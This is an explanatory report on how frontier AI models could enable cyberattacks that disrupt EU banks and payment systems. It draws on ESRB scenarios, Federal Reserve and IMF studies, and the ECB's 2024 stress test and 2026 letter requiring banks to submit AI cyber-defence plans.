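In the mildest scenario, organised criminals get hold of frontier models and attack small and medium-sized banks, investment firms and companies that hold crypto-assets. Several crypto companies go bankrupt. Most of the banks lose little, and the authorities have to resolve only one. The greater damage comes afterwards, when customers of small banks move their deposits to big ones in case theirs is next. Rating agencies then downgrade small banks, which makes borrowing more expensive even for those that weren't attacked.

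This is the most believable of the scenarios, because it requires only that criminals have capable models and that their victims are poorly defended. It is also a rather mild crisis, since much of the money stays in the banking system. If a customer moves €50,000 from a savings bank to a large bank, the savings bank has lost a deposit, but euro area banks as a group have not. The economy would suffer more slowly, as small banks would have less to lend to the local firms that depend on them. The large banks would also grow, so a later failure at one of them would do more damage.

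The next scenario is about espionage. A few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities and attribute them to system noise. The ECB sees more sophisticated attacks but remains convinced that nobody has got in. Payments continue as normal while foreign competitors use stolen plans to win business from European banks.

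The ESRB says the financial system keeps working in this scenario, so it describes an economic loss more than a financial crisis. It matters for financial stability because spies who can read a bank's files may also be able to delete them. The scenario is also almost impossible to test, because if successful spies leave no trace, finding no trace doesn't show whether they were there.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to break into the systems that process payments and settle securities trades. European intelligence services know that the state has the model but wrongly expect it to attack power stations, water plants and the defence industry. The state attacks early because it fears the model will soon leak. It also spreads false information to frighten the public and gives the model to criminals and activists so that they join in. The backup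 arrangements cannot cope, and the ESRB describes the damage to the EU financial sector as systemic and severe.

False information works best during a real outage. Suppose a bank's app stops working on a Friday afternoon and a forged memo appears online, claiming that hackers have wiped the accounts. The bank can deny it, but customers cannot check their balances to see that their money is still there, so a rumour that would normally end within an hour may last all weekend.

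Any of these attacks could reach more victims through shared software. The ESRB points out in its note that the reach depends on the product's market share, so a flaw in a program that 60% of banks use could expose all of them at once.

All three stories assume that EU institutions have little or no access to models as good as the attackers'. That was fair in June but weaker by November, when organisations could apply for Mythos, although access still depended on an American company and the US government. The story of the attack on payment systems also requires operators to miss the intruders, intelligence services to misjudge the target, and backups to fail, all in the same attack. The severity of the crisis would depend a good deal on how long payments were down, which the ESRB never specifies.

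### Payments that do not arrive

A successful attack can spread by interrupting payments, by leaving other banks short of cash, or by frightening people into withdrawing their money.

Attackers can interrupt payments by locking or corrupting the system a bank uses to send them. The bank may have plenty of money but cannot move it, so its customers' wages, rents and bills go unpaid. A builder still waiting for a client's payment then puts off paying for materials. In financial markets, a firm that has bought bonds cannot pay for them, and the seller does not get the cash it needed that afternoon. Chang and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, worked through scenarios for banks and other financial firms and found that interrupted business accounted for most of the losses. An interruption is mostly a nuisance if it lasts hours, as the failure of the ECB's T2 payment system did in 2025, or if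 customers can use another bank.

Banks also depend on one another's payments. Suppose Bank A is due to send Bank B €10 billion today, and B plans to use €8 billion of it to pay Bank C. If A's systems fail and it can't pay, B still owes C the money. B can borrow or use its reserves, the money in its account at the central bank. If it delays the payment instead, C faces the same problem.

This gets worse because Bank A, the attacked bank, can still receive money. In Fedwire, the American central bank's system for large payments, a payment is complete once the Federal Reserve has processed the sender's request, even if the recipient's computers are down. So money keeps flowing into Bank A's account while none leaves it.

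### The New York Fed study

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates how much cash the other banks would be short of, using records of the payments that banks made through Fedwire in 2018. These payments averaged about $2.8 trillion a day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of the total.

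The study took each day's real payments and removed everything that one of those five banks had sent, but kept everything it had received. It then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day reserves and counted a bank as impaired if its reserves were far enough below their usual level.

On average, 6% of institutions were impaired. Because large banks mostly pay other large banks, the affected institutions held about 38% of bank assets, not counting the bank under attack.

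The 38% is the share of the banking system belonging to banks that would end one day with unusually little cash, a strain they would normally survive. The total shortfall averaged $122 billion on the first day, at a time when banks held roughly $2 trillion in reserves. By the fifth day of the same outage, it averaged $1 trillion, about half of those reserves. A bank that can restore its payments overnight is therefore much less dangerous to other banks than one that needs a week.

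The authors varied what failed and for how long:

| What fails | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| One of the five most active banks, for one day | Banks with 38% of assets impaired |
| A provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks, for one day | Banks with 60% of assets impaired |
| One of the five most active banks, for five days | Average shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |
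| The most harmful group of domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets each | At least one of the largest institutions impaired on 9% of days |

The basic calculation makes the doubtful assumption that the other banks don't respond and go on paying exactly as they did on the real day in 2018. Eisenbach and colleagues give some reasons why this could happen. Banks might not notice in time that a large counterparty had stopped sending payments, they might have enough reserves to keep paying anyway, or they might expect the authorities to step in.

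In another version, banks that see their reserves falling hold back their own payments. The impairment measure rises by only about 1%, but the withheld payments approach the value of daily U.S. output, and their potential total is estimated at more than 2.5 times that output. The small rise in impairment is misleading because the measure is based on cash, and a bank that withholds payments keeps its cash while the intended recipients go unpaid.

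An attacker who knew the payment system well could also do more damage by choosing when to strike. Attacking on the worst days of the year for the system as a whole raised the estimated impact by about 11%, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%.

*Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system*, a post on the economists' blog Money and Banking, recommends the study as a model for assessing such risks. But Eisenbach and colleagues assume that the attack has succeeded, so their figures don't measure how likely that is, with or without AI. The figures also describe American banks, and the 38% could be higher or lower for euro area banks because they have different partners and different amounts of reserves.

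### A real attack on a bank supplier

Researchers have checked part of this against a real attack. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) examines an attack that forced a technology provider for American banks to go offline for several days. An earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), records that banks using the provider had trouble sending payments, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time.

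Banks that had no connection with the attack then received fewer payments than they expected and ran short of cash, as in the New York Fed's calculation. Some drew on their reserves and others borrowed, including from the Federal Reserve, according to Kotidis (2023). They also sent payments after normal business hours, which helped keep the shortage from spreading to more banks.

Backup plans at the provider and its customers cut the effect on payments by more than half, and large banks coped better than small ones. The case is the best available evidence on how a cyberattack spreads through payments. It shows that the chain of missing payments the ESRB fears can happen, but here ordinary precautions and a central bank willing to keep its payment system open late were enough to stop it.

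These measures worked because the banks knew who owed what to whom. If attackers change or destroy the records, a bank that borrows from the central bank has cash but does not know whom to pay. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might then need to declare a bank holiday, closing banks while staff work out the true balances. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that makes a payment based on false records cannot simply reverse the payment.

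### When depositors and lenders leave

A loss of confidence can spread even further, because it can reach banks that have no computer link to the hacked bank and are owed nothing by it. Customers who hear that hackers have got into one bank don't know whether their own bank uses the same software, and their bank may not know either. Moving their money takes only a few minutes, so some of them do it just in case. Their bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it has to find cash by borrowing or selling assets, perhaps at a loss. Other lenders notice and refuse to renew the short-term loans the bank relies on, so it needs still more cash.

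Deposit insurance makes this less likely for households, since the EU guarantees deposits up to €100,000 per person at each bank. A company with €20 million in its account for next week's wages has much more reason to worry.

According to Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk*, the ESRB said in a 2020 report that a cyber incident can become a systemic crisis when it erodes trust in the financial system. In the 2026 note, the ESRB adds that the public may overreact to a series of short disruptions, even if each does little harm.

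In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry because the first in the queue get their money and the last may not. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that if a cyberattack has stopped the bank from paying anyone, customers gain nothing by being first. This could give the bank time to recover. It could also lead frightened customers to withdraw money from the parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks where nothing is wrong.

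The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked for such withdrawals in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 and found that smaller American banks lost deposits after a cyberattack. The outflows were modest but lasted for some time, and the IMF found no serious "cyber run". Most reported losses from cyber incidents were also small, at around half a million dollars. However, the IMF estimated that the rare extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion.

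A loss of $2.5 billion could ruin a small bank, but a very large one could cover it from a few months' profit. The deposit figures fit the first part of the ESRB's scenario, in which customers leave a small bank after an attack, but do not support the second, in which they also leave small banks that were not attacked. However, the IMF's data come from a period when attacks on banks were mostly isolated, and customers might behave differently if attacks on five banks were in the news in the same week.

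### The case that cyberattacks are not systemic

Some economists think this risk is overblown. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) argued in *Cyber risk as systemic risk* that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to cause a systemic crisis in normal times, almost regardless of its severity. Security expert Schneier recommended the essay in *Financial Cyber Risk Is Not Systemic Risk* and said that it matched experience so far.

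They distinguish between the cause of a financial crisis and its trigger. In their view, crises happen because banks and investors have taken too much risk, usually with borrowed money. Once that has happened, many things can trigger a collapse, including a cyberattack. Otherwise, an attack causes a costly disruption, which people wait out because they believe the authorities will deal with it.

Danielsson and colleagues consider what would happen if all of a country's cash machines, or even its payment system, stopped working for a few days. In 2016, they thought, this would have been only frustrating and expensive. On 1 October 2008 it could have been disastrous, because people were already turning their bank balances into cash and the euro area and Britain may have been only hours from running out of banknotes. An attacker who wants to cause a crisis therefore has to be lucky with the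 timing, create the panic some other way, or keep hidden access for years until the right moment comes.

*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) states that no cyberattack anywhere has yet triggered a systemic event.

The same paper also supports the claim about timing. It repeats the calculation for the market panic at the start of the pandemic. In late February and early March 2020, an attack on one of the five largest banks would have done about 50% more damage to other banks than in the rest of that year. Banks make more payments when markets are in turmoil, and a larger share of those payments goes through the biggest banks. The estimated damage started to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of cash. This suggests that a central bank's response to a financial panic also makes a cyberattack less dangerous, even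 if that is not its purpose.

Eisenbach and colleagues find the timing more worrying than Danielsson and colleagues, who treat the coincidence of an attack with a fragile market as luck. An attacker can read the financial news, and a criminal may reasonably expect a bank to pay a ransom faster while markets are falling. A war can also cause both the market fragility and the attack, by frightening investors and giving a hostile state a reason to attack.

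Even if the sceptics are right, the frequency of attacks could also matter. They count one systemic crisis every 42 years in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's financial system is fragile enough for a cyberattack to cause a crisis for six months in every 42 years, and that severe attacks come at random, once a decade on average. A severe attack would then hit during a fragile period about once in 840 years. If AI made severe attacks ten times as frequent, that would happen about once in 84 years.

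Vujčić's speech can partly answer the sceptics. Most of it described the kind of financial fragility that Danielsson and colleagues say must already exist for a cyberattack to cause a crisis. He also considered the banks resilient, so the euro area in November 2026 was not as fragile as the financial system was in October 2008. But anyone who accepts both the sceptics' theory and his account of the markets should worry more about a cyberattack now than in a calm year.

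Danielsson has since given the subject more prominence. His 2026 lecture slides on artificial intelligence list cyber risk first among four ways in which AI makes the financial system vulnerable. He calls it a "double coincidence" because the effect of an attack still depends on the state of the system it hits.

### What AI could change

In 2016 Danielsson and colleagues thought only the largest states had the resources to cause a systemic crisis with a cyberattack, since it would take years of work on many systems and their backups. In the ESRB's worst scenario, the attacker is a second-tier cyber power with a stolen or leaked AI model. If AI can do most of the skilled work, more states could attempt such an attack, including some with less to lose from a collapse of European finance.

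AI could also make attacks overlap. According to the ESRB, the financial system's stability relies on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping". Twenty banks in trouble on the same day would compete for the same lenders and security specialists.

The New York Fed study offers some support for this concern. It found that on 9% of days in 2018, some group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could have impaired at least one of the largest institutions by jointly failing to pay. Including the American branches of foreign banks raised this to 72% of days. Small banks are easier to break into than large ones, so an attacker who could take over many of them at once might not need to get through a large bank's defences.

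However, these groups were found by searching confidential payment records, and Money and Banking notes that such detailed data are not normally public. Attackers who picked small banks at random would probably do much less damage, but they might be able to find these groups if they had already spent months inside the system reading its records, as in the espionage scenario.

There is no good evidence yet that AI has produced a wave of simultaneous, successful attacks on banks. The Chinese operation of 2025 comes closest, but it succeeded against only a few of its targets. The tests of Mythos involved one simulated company at a time. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open how AI will affect systemic cyber risk over the medium term, and say this will depend on who has access to the best models, on computing power and on economic incentives. However, a supervisor who waited for evidence of such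 a wave would be preparing too late.

### Georgieva's claim

The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, went further than the ESRB's warning when she said that Mythos-class AI "can be used to destroy the financial system". The Next Web quoted her claim without its context. The claim is hard to disprove if "can" means only that such an attack is conceivable, but the evidence falls well short of showing that Mythos-class models have this capability.

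To destroy even Europe's part of the financial system, attackers would have to ruin the records and backups at several institutions that nobody else can replace, and keep them from recovering for longer than central banks could fill the gap with emergency loans. Stopping payments for a day would not be enough. Researchers have published no test in which an AI model did such lasting damage to even one well-defended bank. In the real attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, the shortage of cash spread to other banks but no further. Two years earlier, the IMF's own economists had found only modest withdrawals after cyberattacks, but they were writing before Mythos existed.

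Georgieva may have chosen a strong word to get governments to act, and a warning about liquidity shortfalls in wholesale payment systems would have received less attention. The ESRB's more cautious statement, that these models are "a source of systemic risks", is easier to defend. It requires only that AI has made a crisis more likely, which could be true even if a crisis remains improbable.

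## The ECB's demand that banks prepare for AI-enabled attacks

In January 2024, more than two years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the ECB asked 109 of the banks it supervises to suppose that hackers had got past every defence and badly damaged the databases behind their core systems. The banks had to show how they would keep serving customers and restore the systems. The ECB (2024) published the results that July, and they are a useful starting point for judging how ready banks were when the new models arrived.

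### The 2024 stress test

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. They had to show that they could start their crisis plans, work out which services had failed, inform customers and the police, and find workarounds until the systems were running again. Supervisors chose 28 of the banks for a harder exercise. These banks had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them.

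A recovery plan can look complete and still fail. A bank might write that it can restore its account records from a backup within six hours, then find during a real attempt that the backup is incomplete, or that the passwords for it were on the system the attackers wrecked. The other 81 banks, about three-quarters of the participants, did not have to attempt a recovery, so the ECB learned mainly what they expected to be able to do.

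The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but had room to improve. It wanted them to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, understand their dependence on technology providers and estimate their likely losses properly. Each bank received its own recommendations. The Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) reports that the results came a week after the faulty CrowdStrike update and would not change how much capital a bank had to hold.

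The scenario began after the defences had failed, so the test did not measure how often attackers get in, which is where AI is likely to make the most difference. The recovery results are still useful because a bank has to restore its data however the intruder entered. But AI could also make recovery harder. A bank that restores an old copy of its systems also restores the old flaw, and an attacker who can build an exploit within hours may get back in before the bank installs the patch.

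The test also covered each bank separately, so it could not show what would happen if many were attacked on the same day. *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026) mentions that supervisors have run simulations of a system-wide crisis since 2023, possibly with their own computers out of action. Those exercises can show whether supervisors would share information in time, but not whether twenty banks could restore their databases at once.

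Elderson reported that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the test's findings by June 2026. That had taken nearly two years, and the rest may well include the hardest repairs, since banks have an incentive to start with the easy ones.

Other reviews were less encouraging. In November 2025 the ECB (2025) told banks to do more to fix known weaknesses in cyber resilience and in their arrangements with providers. A year later, Walker reported that the ECB still found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. This doesn't contradict the more encouraging results, because a bank can repair what one exercise exposed while supervisors find new problems elsewhere.

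### From Elderson's call to Buch's letter

Before it knew about Mythos, the ECB had already planned to focus on banks' technology and their ability to keep working through disruption. *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) lists this as the ECB's second priority for those three years. Mythos made the work more urgent.

On 13 May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, Frank Elderson called on banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to *Why the European Central Bank Is Urging Banks to Enhance Cybersecurity* (Miller, 2026). In the last week of May, the ECB brought the banks together to discuss frontier models and the practical steps banks should take.

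Elderson gave his fuller argument on 3 June at a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich, where he argued that a bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to operate. His example was the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023, ransomware hit its New York branch and disrupted settlement of US government bond trades. The bank had the money to meet its obligations, but reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to do so.

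He conceded that some banks were still poorly prepared and that smaller ones would find the cost harder to bear, but he said that high bank profits made it a good time to invest. He also announced that the ECB would write to the banks.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent the letter to the chief executives of all significant institutions on 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning. In Buch (2026), *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, she wrote that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones. She called this a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool. Most of what she asked for was therefore familiar security work, to be done faster and on more systems.

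### What the letter asks of banks

Each bank had to write an action plan with concrete measures, the resources to pay for them, named responsibilities and dates. An annex lists six areas for the plan to cover, with suggested actions in each.

A bank cannot repair software it does not know it has, so Buch wanted banks to identify all their technology, including open-source components and programs from outside suppliers, and then scan it for flaws. She said they could use AI tools for this work if they first assessed the risks of those tools and kept people in charge of them. She also told banks to promptly address the weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in the 2024 test.

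Since no bank can fix everything at once, she proposed starting with systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, then moving to those in the cloud and in the bank's own data centres, with special attention to critical internal systems and security tools. Security tools matter because an attacker who controls the monitoring software can hide everything else they do. Banks should also reduce the number of systems that face the internet.

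Buch told banks to prepare for more patches, arriving more often, and to employ enough people to handle them. They need an emergency procedure for applying urgent fixes while keeping services stable. She did not say how many days a bank may take to apply a patch.

Detection means watching access records and network traffic for signs of an intruder. Buch advised banks to assume that some attackers will get through the outer defences. If a bank divides its network into separate parts and keeps checking the identity of every user and program, it can stop an attacker with one stolen password from reaching the whole network.

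To prepare for recovery, banks should regularly test their backups and their ability to switch to a second system. Buch suggested rehearsing attacks that come very fast, destroy data, use previously unknown flaws or disable a cloud service. She also wanted banks to share information about flaws and attacks through secure channels, which would help banks that criminals have not yet attacked.

Banks should find out whether their technology providers are ready for faster patching, and should provide for emergency changes in their contracts. Buch reminded banks that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from the services they outsource.

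She placed the main responsibility with each bank's management body, the board members and top executives who run and oversee it. They have to decide whether the budget, staff and limits on acceptable risk are still adequate. Banks already seem attentive to cyber risk. In a global industry survey that Elderson cited, 86% of banks' chief risk officers called cybersecurity and technology a top priority for the coming year, compared with 62% for borrowers failing to repay. It is less clear whether boards will pay for a new payment system.

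The annex ends with a suggestion that banks could also reconsider their lending policies. Buch gave no details, but a factory shut down by ransomware may be unable to repay its loan, so a lender has some reason to ask about its customers' cyber defences.

In return, the ECB gave banks some time by moving its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to adjust inspections case by case. It could also relax the timetable for fixing older weaknesses outside the areas covered by the letter. This was sensible, because the staff who answer questionnaires are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing systems. But it meant supervisors had to read the plans without that year's answers to compare them with.

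### Legal duties and supervisory expectations

FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans* describes the letter as an order. Buch's wording was softer. She wrote that the plan "should be submitted" and offered the detailed actions for banks to consider. However, DORA already legally requires much of what she asked for. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) describes the ECB as using DORA to turn attention to cyber resilience.

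| Subject | Duty under DORA and its detailed rules | What Buch added |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Scan systems behind critical functions at least weekly | Consider AI tools for scanning |
| Ranking systems | Classify systems and review the classification yearly | Start with those facing the internet |
| Patching | Set deadlines for installing patches | Prepare for more patches, more often |
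| Detection | Have ways to detect unusual activity | Monitor more closely and use AI defences |
| Recovery | Keep backups and test recovery plans | Rehearse very fast or destructive attacks |
| Providers | Stay responsible for outsourced services | Check that providers can patch faster |
| Board | Bear final responsibility for technology risk | Reconsider budgets, staff and risk limits |
| Action plan | No specific duty to write this one | Submit it by 31 October 2026 |

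Banks must set a deadline for patching, but neither DORA nor Buch's letter specifies how long it should be. If a bank sets a 30-day deadline and meets it, a supervisor who objects would have to argue that 30 days is too long for that particular system, given how quickly attackers can now build an exploit.

Elderson had explained in June that the good practices the ECB recommends are not legally binding, and that a bank can comply fully with the law without following any of them if it has other methods that suit its business better. This flexibility is useful because a savings bank that rents nearly all its software needs a different plan from a bank that writes its own.

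A bank that ignores the letter could still face enforcement. Each significant institution has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national supervisors, which will discuss the plan, monitor progress and can set a deadline for fixing any weakness it finds. The ECB says in its annual report on supervision that it escalates its measures where necessary, and PwC Legal notes that missing such a deadline can trigger binding enforcement. The ECB can then restrict the bank's business, fine it, or order it to fix the problem or hold more capital.

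Requiring a bank to hold extra capital is an odd remedy for slow patching, because the capital only covers losses. The requirement may still push the bank to patch faster, since shareholders dislike it. Ordering the bank to take a dangerous system off the internet would do more for security, though it might also cut off the customers who use that system.

### What is known of the plans

The ECB has said little about the plans banks submitted. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers on 9 November, the ECB said it was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices. On 7 December, Buch said the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Neither account gives the number of banks that met the deadline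 or the share whose plans fell short.

Five weeks is a short time to read and compare more than a hundred plans. But the whole process has been slow compared with the technology. The deadline fell nearly seven months after the Mythos announcement, and by August Chinese models had already matched Mythos on the simpler cybersecurity tests. Buch also asked for immediate measures, so a conscientious bank would have started work in July, but a less conscientious one could have spent the months before the deadline just writing its plan.

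The plans also have the same weakness as the 2024 questionnaire, because they describe what a bank intends to do. A plan to halve patching time is encouraging, but a supervisor would learn more from a record of how long the bank took to install its last fifty urgent patches. Another round of real recovery tests, this time at more than 28 banks, would also be more informative.

Buch promised to compare the plans across banks and send them the conclusions. This could be the most valuable part of the exercise, because no bank can see the others' plans. If sixty banks name the same company as their emergency replacement for a failed cloud provider, each plan may look sound even though that company could not take on sixty banks in a weekend.

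### Faster patching and faulty updates

Buch asked for both quick fixes and stable services, and these aims conflict when a bank saves time by testing less.

In the earlier example, a bank has 20 exploitable flaws a year, and attackers have an exploit for each after one day. If the bank cuts its patching time from 30 days to 11, its total exposure falls by 380 days a year. If each day of exposure carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious break-in, the bank avoids one break-in about every 13 years. But suppose the shorter tests raise the chance that a patch stops the bank's payments from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Over 20 patches a year, that means one extra outage about every 12 or 13 years.

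With these invented numbers, hurrying prevents about as many break-ins as it causes faulty updates, and the bank should probably hurry. It knows when it installed an update and can usually remove it, whereas after a break-in it may not know for weeks what the attackers took or changed. But if the system is hard to reach and the daily chance of a break-in is only 1 in 50,000, hurrying prevents one break-in every 130 years and still causes an outage every 12 or 13 years. In that case the bank should keep the longer tests, unless a break-in would do at least ten times as much harm as an outage. This supports Buch's advice to start with systems that face the internet, and is a good argument against a single deadline for all systems.

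Rapid patching can also put the financial system as a whole at risk. Break-ins at a hundred banks would often happen on different days, but a faulty update from a shared supplier could stop every bank that installed it that morning. A bank has little reason to consider this when it sets its own timetable. Supervisors, who have all the banks' plans, could check whether most banks intend to install the same urgent patches within the same few hours, and could ask suppliers and banks to test the patches on less important machines first.

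Some banks may make room for urgent work by postponing other changes. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that HSBC's technology teams are setting aside non-mandatory system changes amid warnings about AI and about threats to encryption. Making fewer changes also reduces accidents, but the danger is that a bank will treat replacing an old but working system as optional and put it off for another year.

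### Old systems and other companies' software

Buch told banks to replace or update technology that its makers no longer support, and to add protection around anything they cannot replace. For many banks, shielding an old payment program this way is the realistic choice for now. The program's flaws remain, but an attacker has to get through several other systems to reach them.

Replacing such a program takes years and is itself risky. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, even though nobody had attacked the bank. A supervisor who rushes banks into modernising could cause several such failures, so it makes sense that Buch listed modernisation as longer-term work.

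She could do even less about software that banks buy. A bank may be fully accountable for a supplier's program and still have no right to change it. It can ask when a patch will come, but a small bank that asks a giant software company to hurry is unlikely to get an answer from anyone who can help. It can also disconnect the program or look for another supplier, though switching is often impractical.

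The letter may also cause a lot of duplicate work. If every significant institution asks the same 30 large providers how prepared they are, each provider will answer much the same questions more than a hundred times. A shared assessment would take less work and be harder for a provider to ignore. The ESRB, which welcomed the letter, had also called on AI companies and software makers to act, but Buch's letter went only to banks.

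The ECB's demand did not go to all banks, although the ESRB's mildest scenario begins with attacks on small and medium-sized firms. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) expects national supervisors such as Germany's BaFin to make similar demands, and advises smaller banks to start preparing now. Until those demands come, criminals can guess that small banks, unlike large ones, have not had to write a plan.

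### The call for "quick and dirty" answers

On Risk.net, Clancy reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on large technology companies' poor patching. The calls came on 3 December, a month after the plans were due.

The demand for speed is reasonable. The ECB took three months to send its letter and gave banks almost four more to reply, and a careful review will take longer. An imperfect measure taken in time can be better than a good one that comes after an attack. The ECB could, for instance, publish a short weekly list of the flaws that banks should fix first. It could also state in advance which tests a bank may shorten for an emergency patch. At present, many managers will wait, because a manager who skips a test and causes an outage has to explain that decision to the supervisor, while one who waits can point to the normal procedure.

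Acting quickly also carries risks. If a weekly list leaves out a dangerous flaw, banks may neglect it because the supervisor did not mention it. Permission to shorten tests would need an end date and clear limits, or banks would use it to save money. But these are reasons to design the measures carefully and correct them often. The ECB has already shown with its questionnaire that it can change a timetable at short notice.

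The complaint about technology companies concerns the larger gap. Buch's letter puts pressure only on banks, which cannot write the missing patches for their suppliers' software. The authorities have less leverage over the technology companies that can, at least until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Governments could act sooner by refusing to renew contracts with companies that leave known flaws open, and banks could do the same if they negotiated together.

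Software makers can also argue in their defence that a hurried patch could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. "Poor patching" could mean late patches or faulty ones, and pressure to release patches sooner tends to produce more faulty ones. A useful rule would therefore require fast patches, released in stages, with a quick way to withdraw faulty updates.

Most of the measures the ECB has asked for would be worth having even if the AI threat turned out to be smaller than feared. A tested backup, for example, also helps after an ordinary breakdown. Someone could still argue that the ECB has asked for too much. A&O Shearman points to the relatively few cybersecurity incidents that the European authorities counted for 2025, but that was before Mythos.

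### What British and American authorities asked for

British authorities acted earlier. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". In June a joint group of industry and authorities issued guidance for financial firms. Buch listed all of these as further reading in her letter, so the ECB evidently saw no great conflict between the British approach and its own. The Bank of England also published a report on AI risks in July, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

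Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can restore each important service, such as payments, before the disruption becomes intolerable for customers. Each bank sets that limit in advance, and it applies whether an AI-equipped attacker or a bad update causes the disruption. This helps banks somewhat in weighing fast patching against stability, because outages from attacks and from faulty patches count against the same limit.

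US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk by the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). American banks still had to follow general security rules, including one requiring them to report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours, and supervisors can also press a bank privately.

The ECB's letter also covers the European units of the American banks JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) describes the letter as a preview of what American regulators may eventually require. European banks were the first to face a formal deadline, although American banking had the better tools first through JPMorgan's early access to Mythos.
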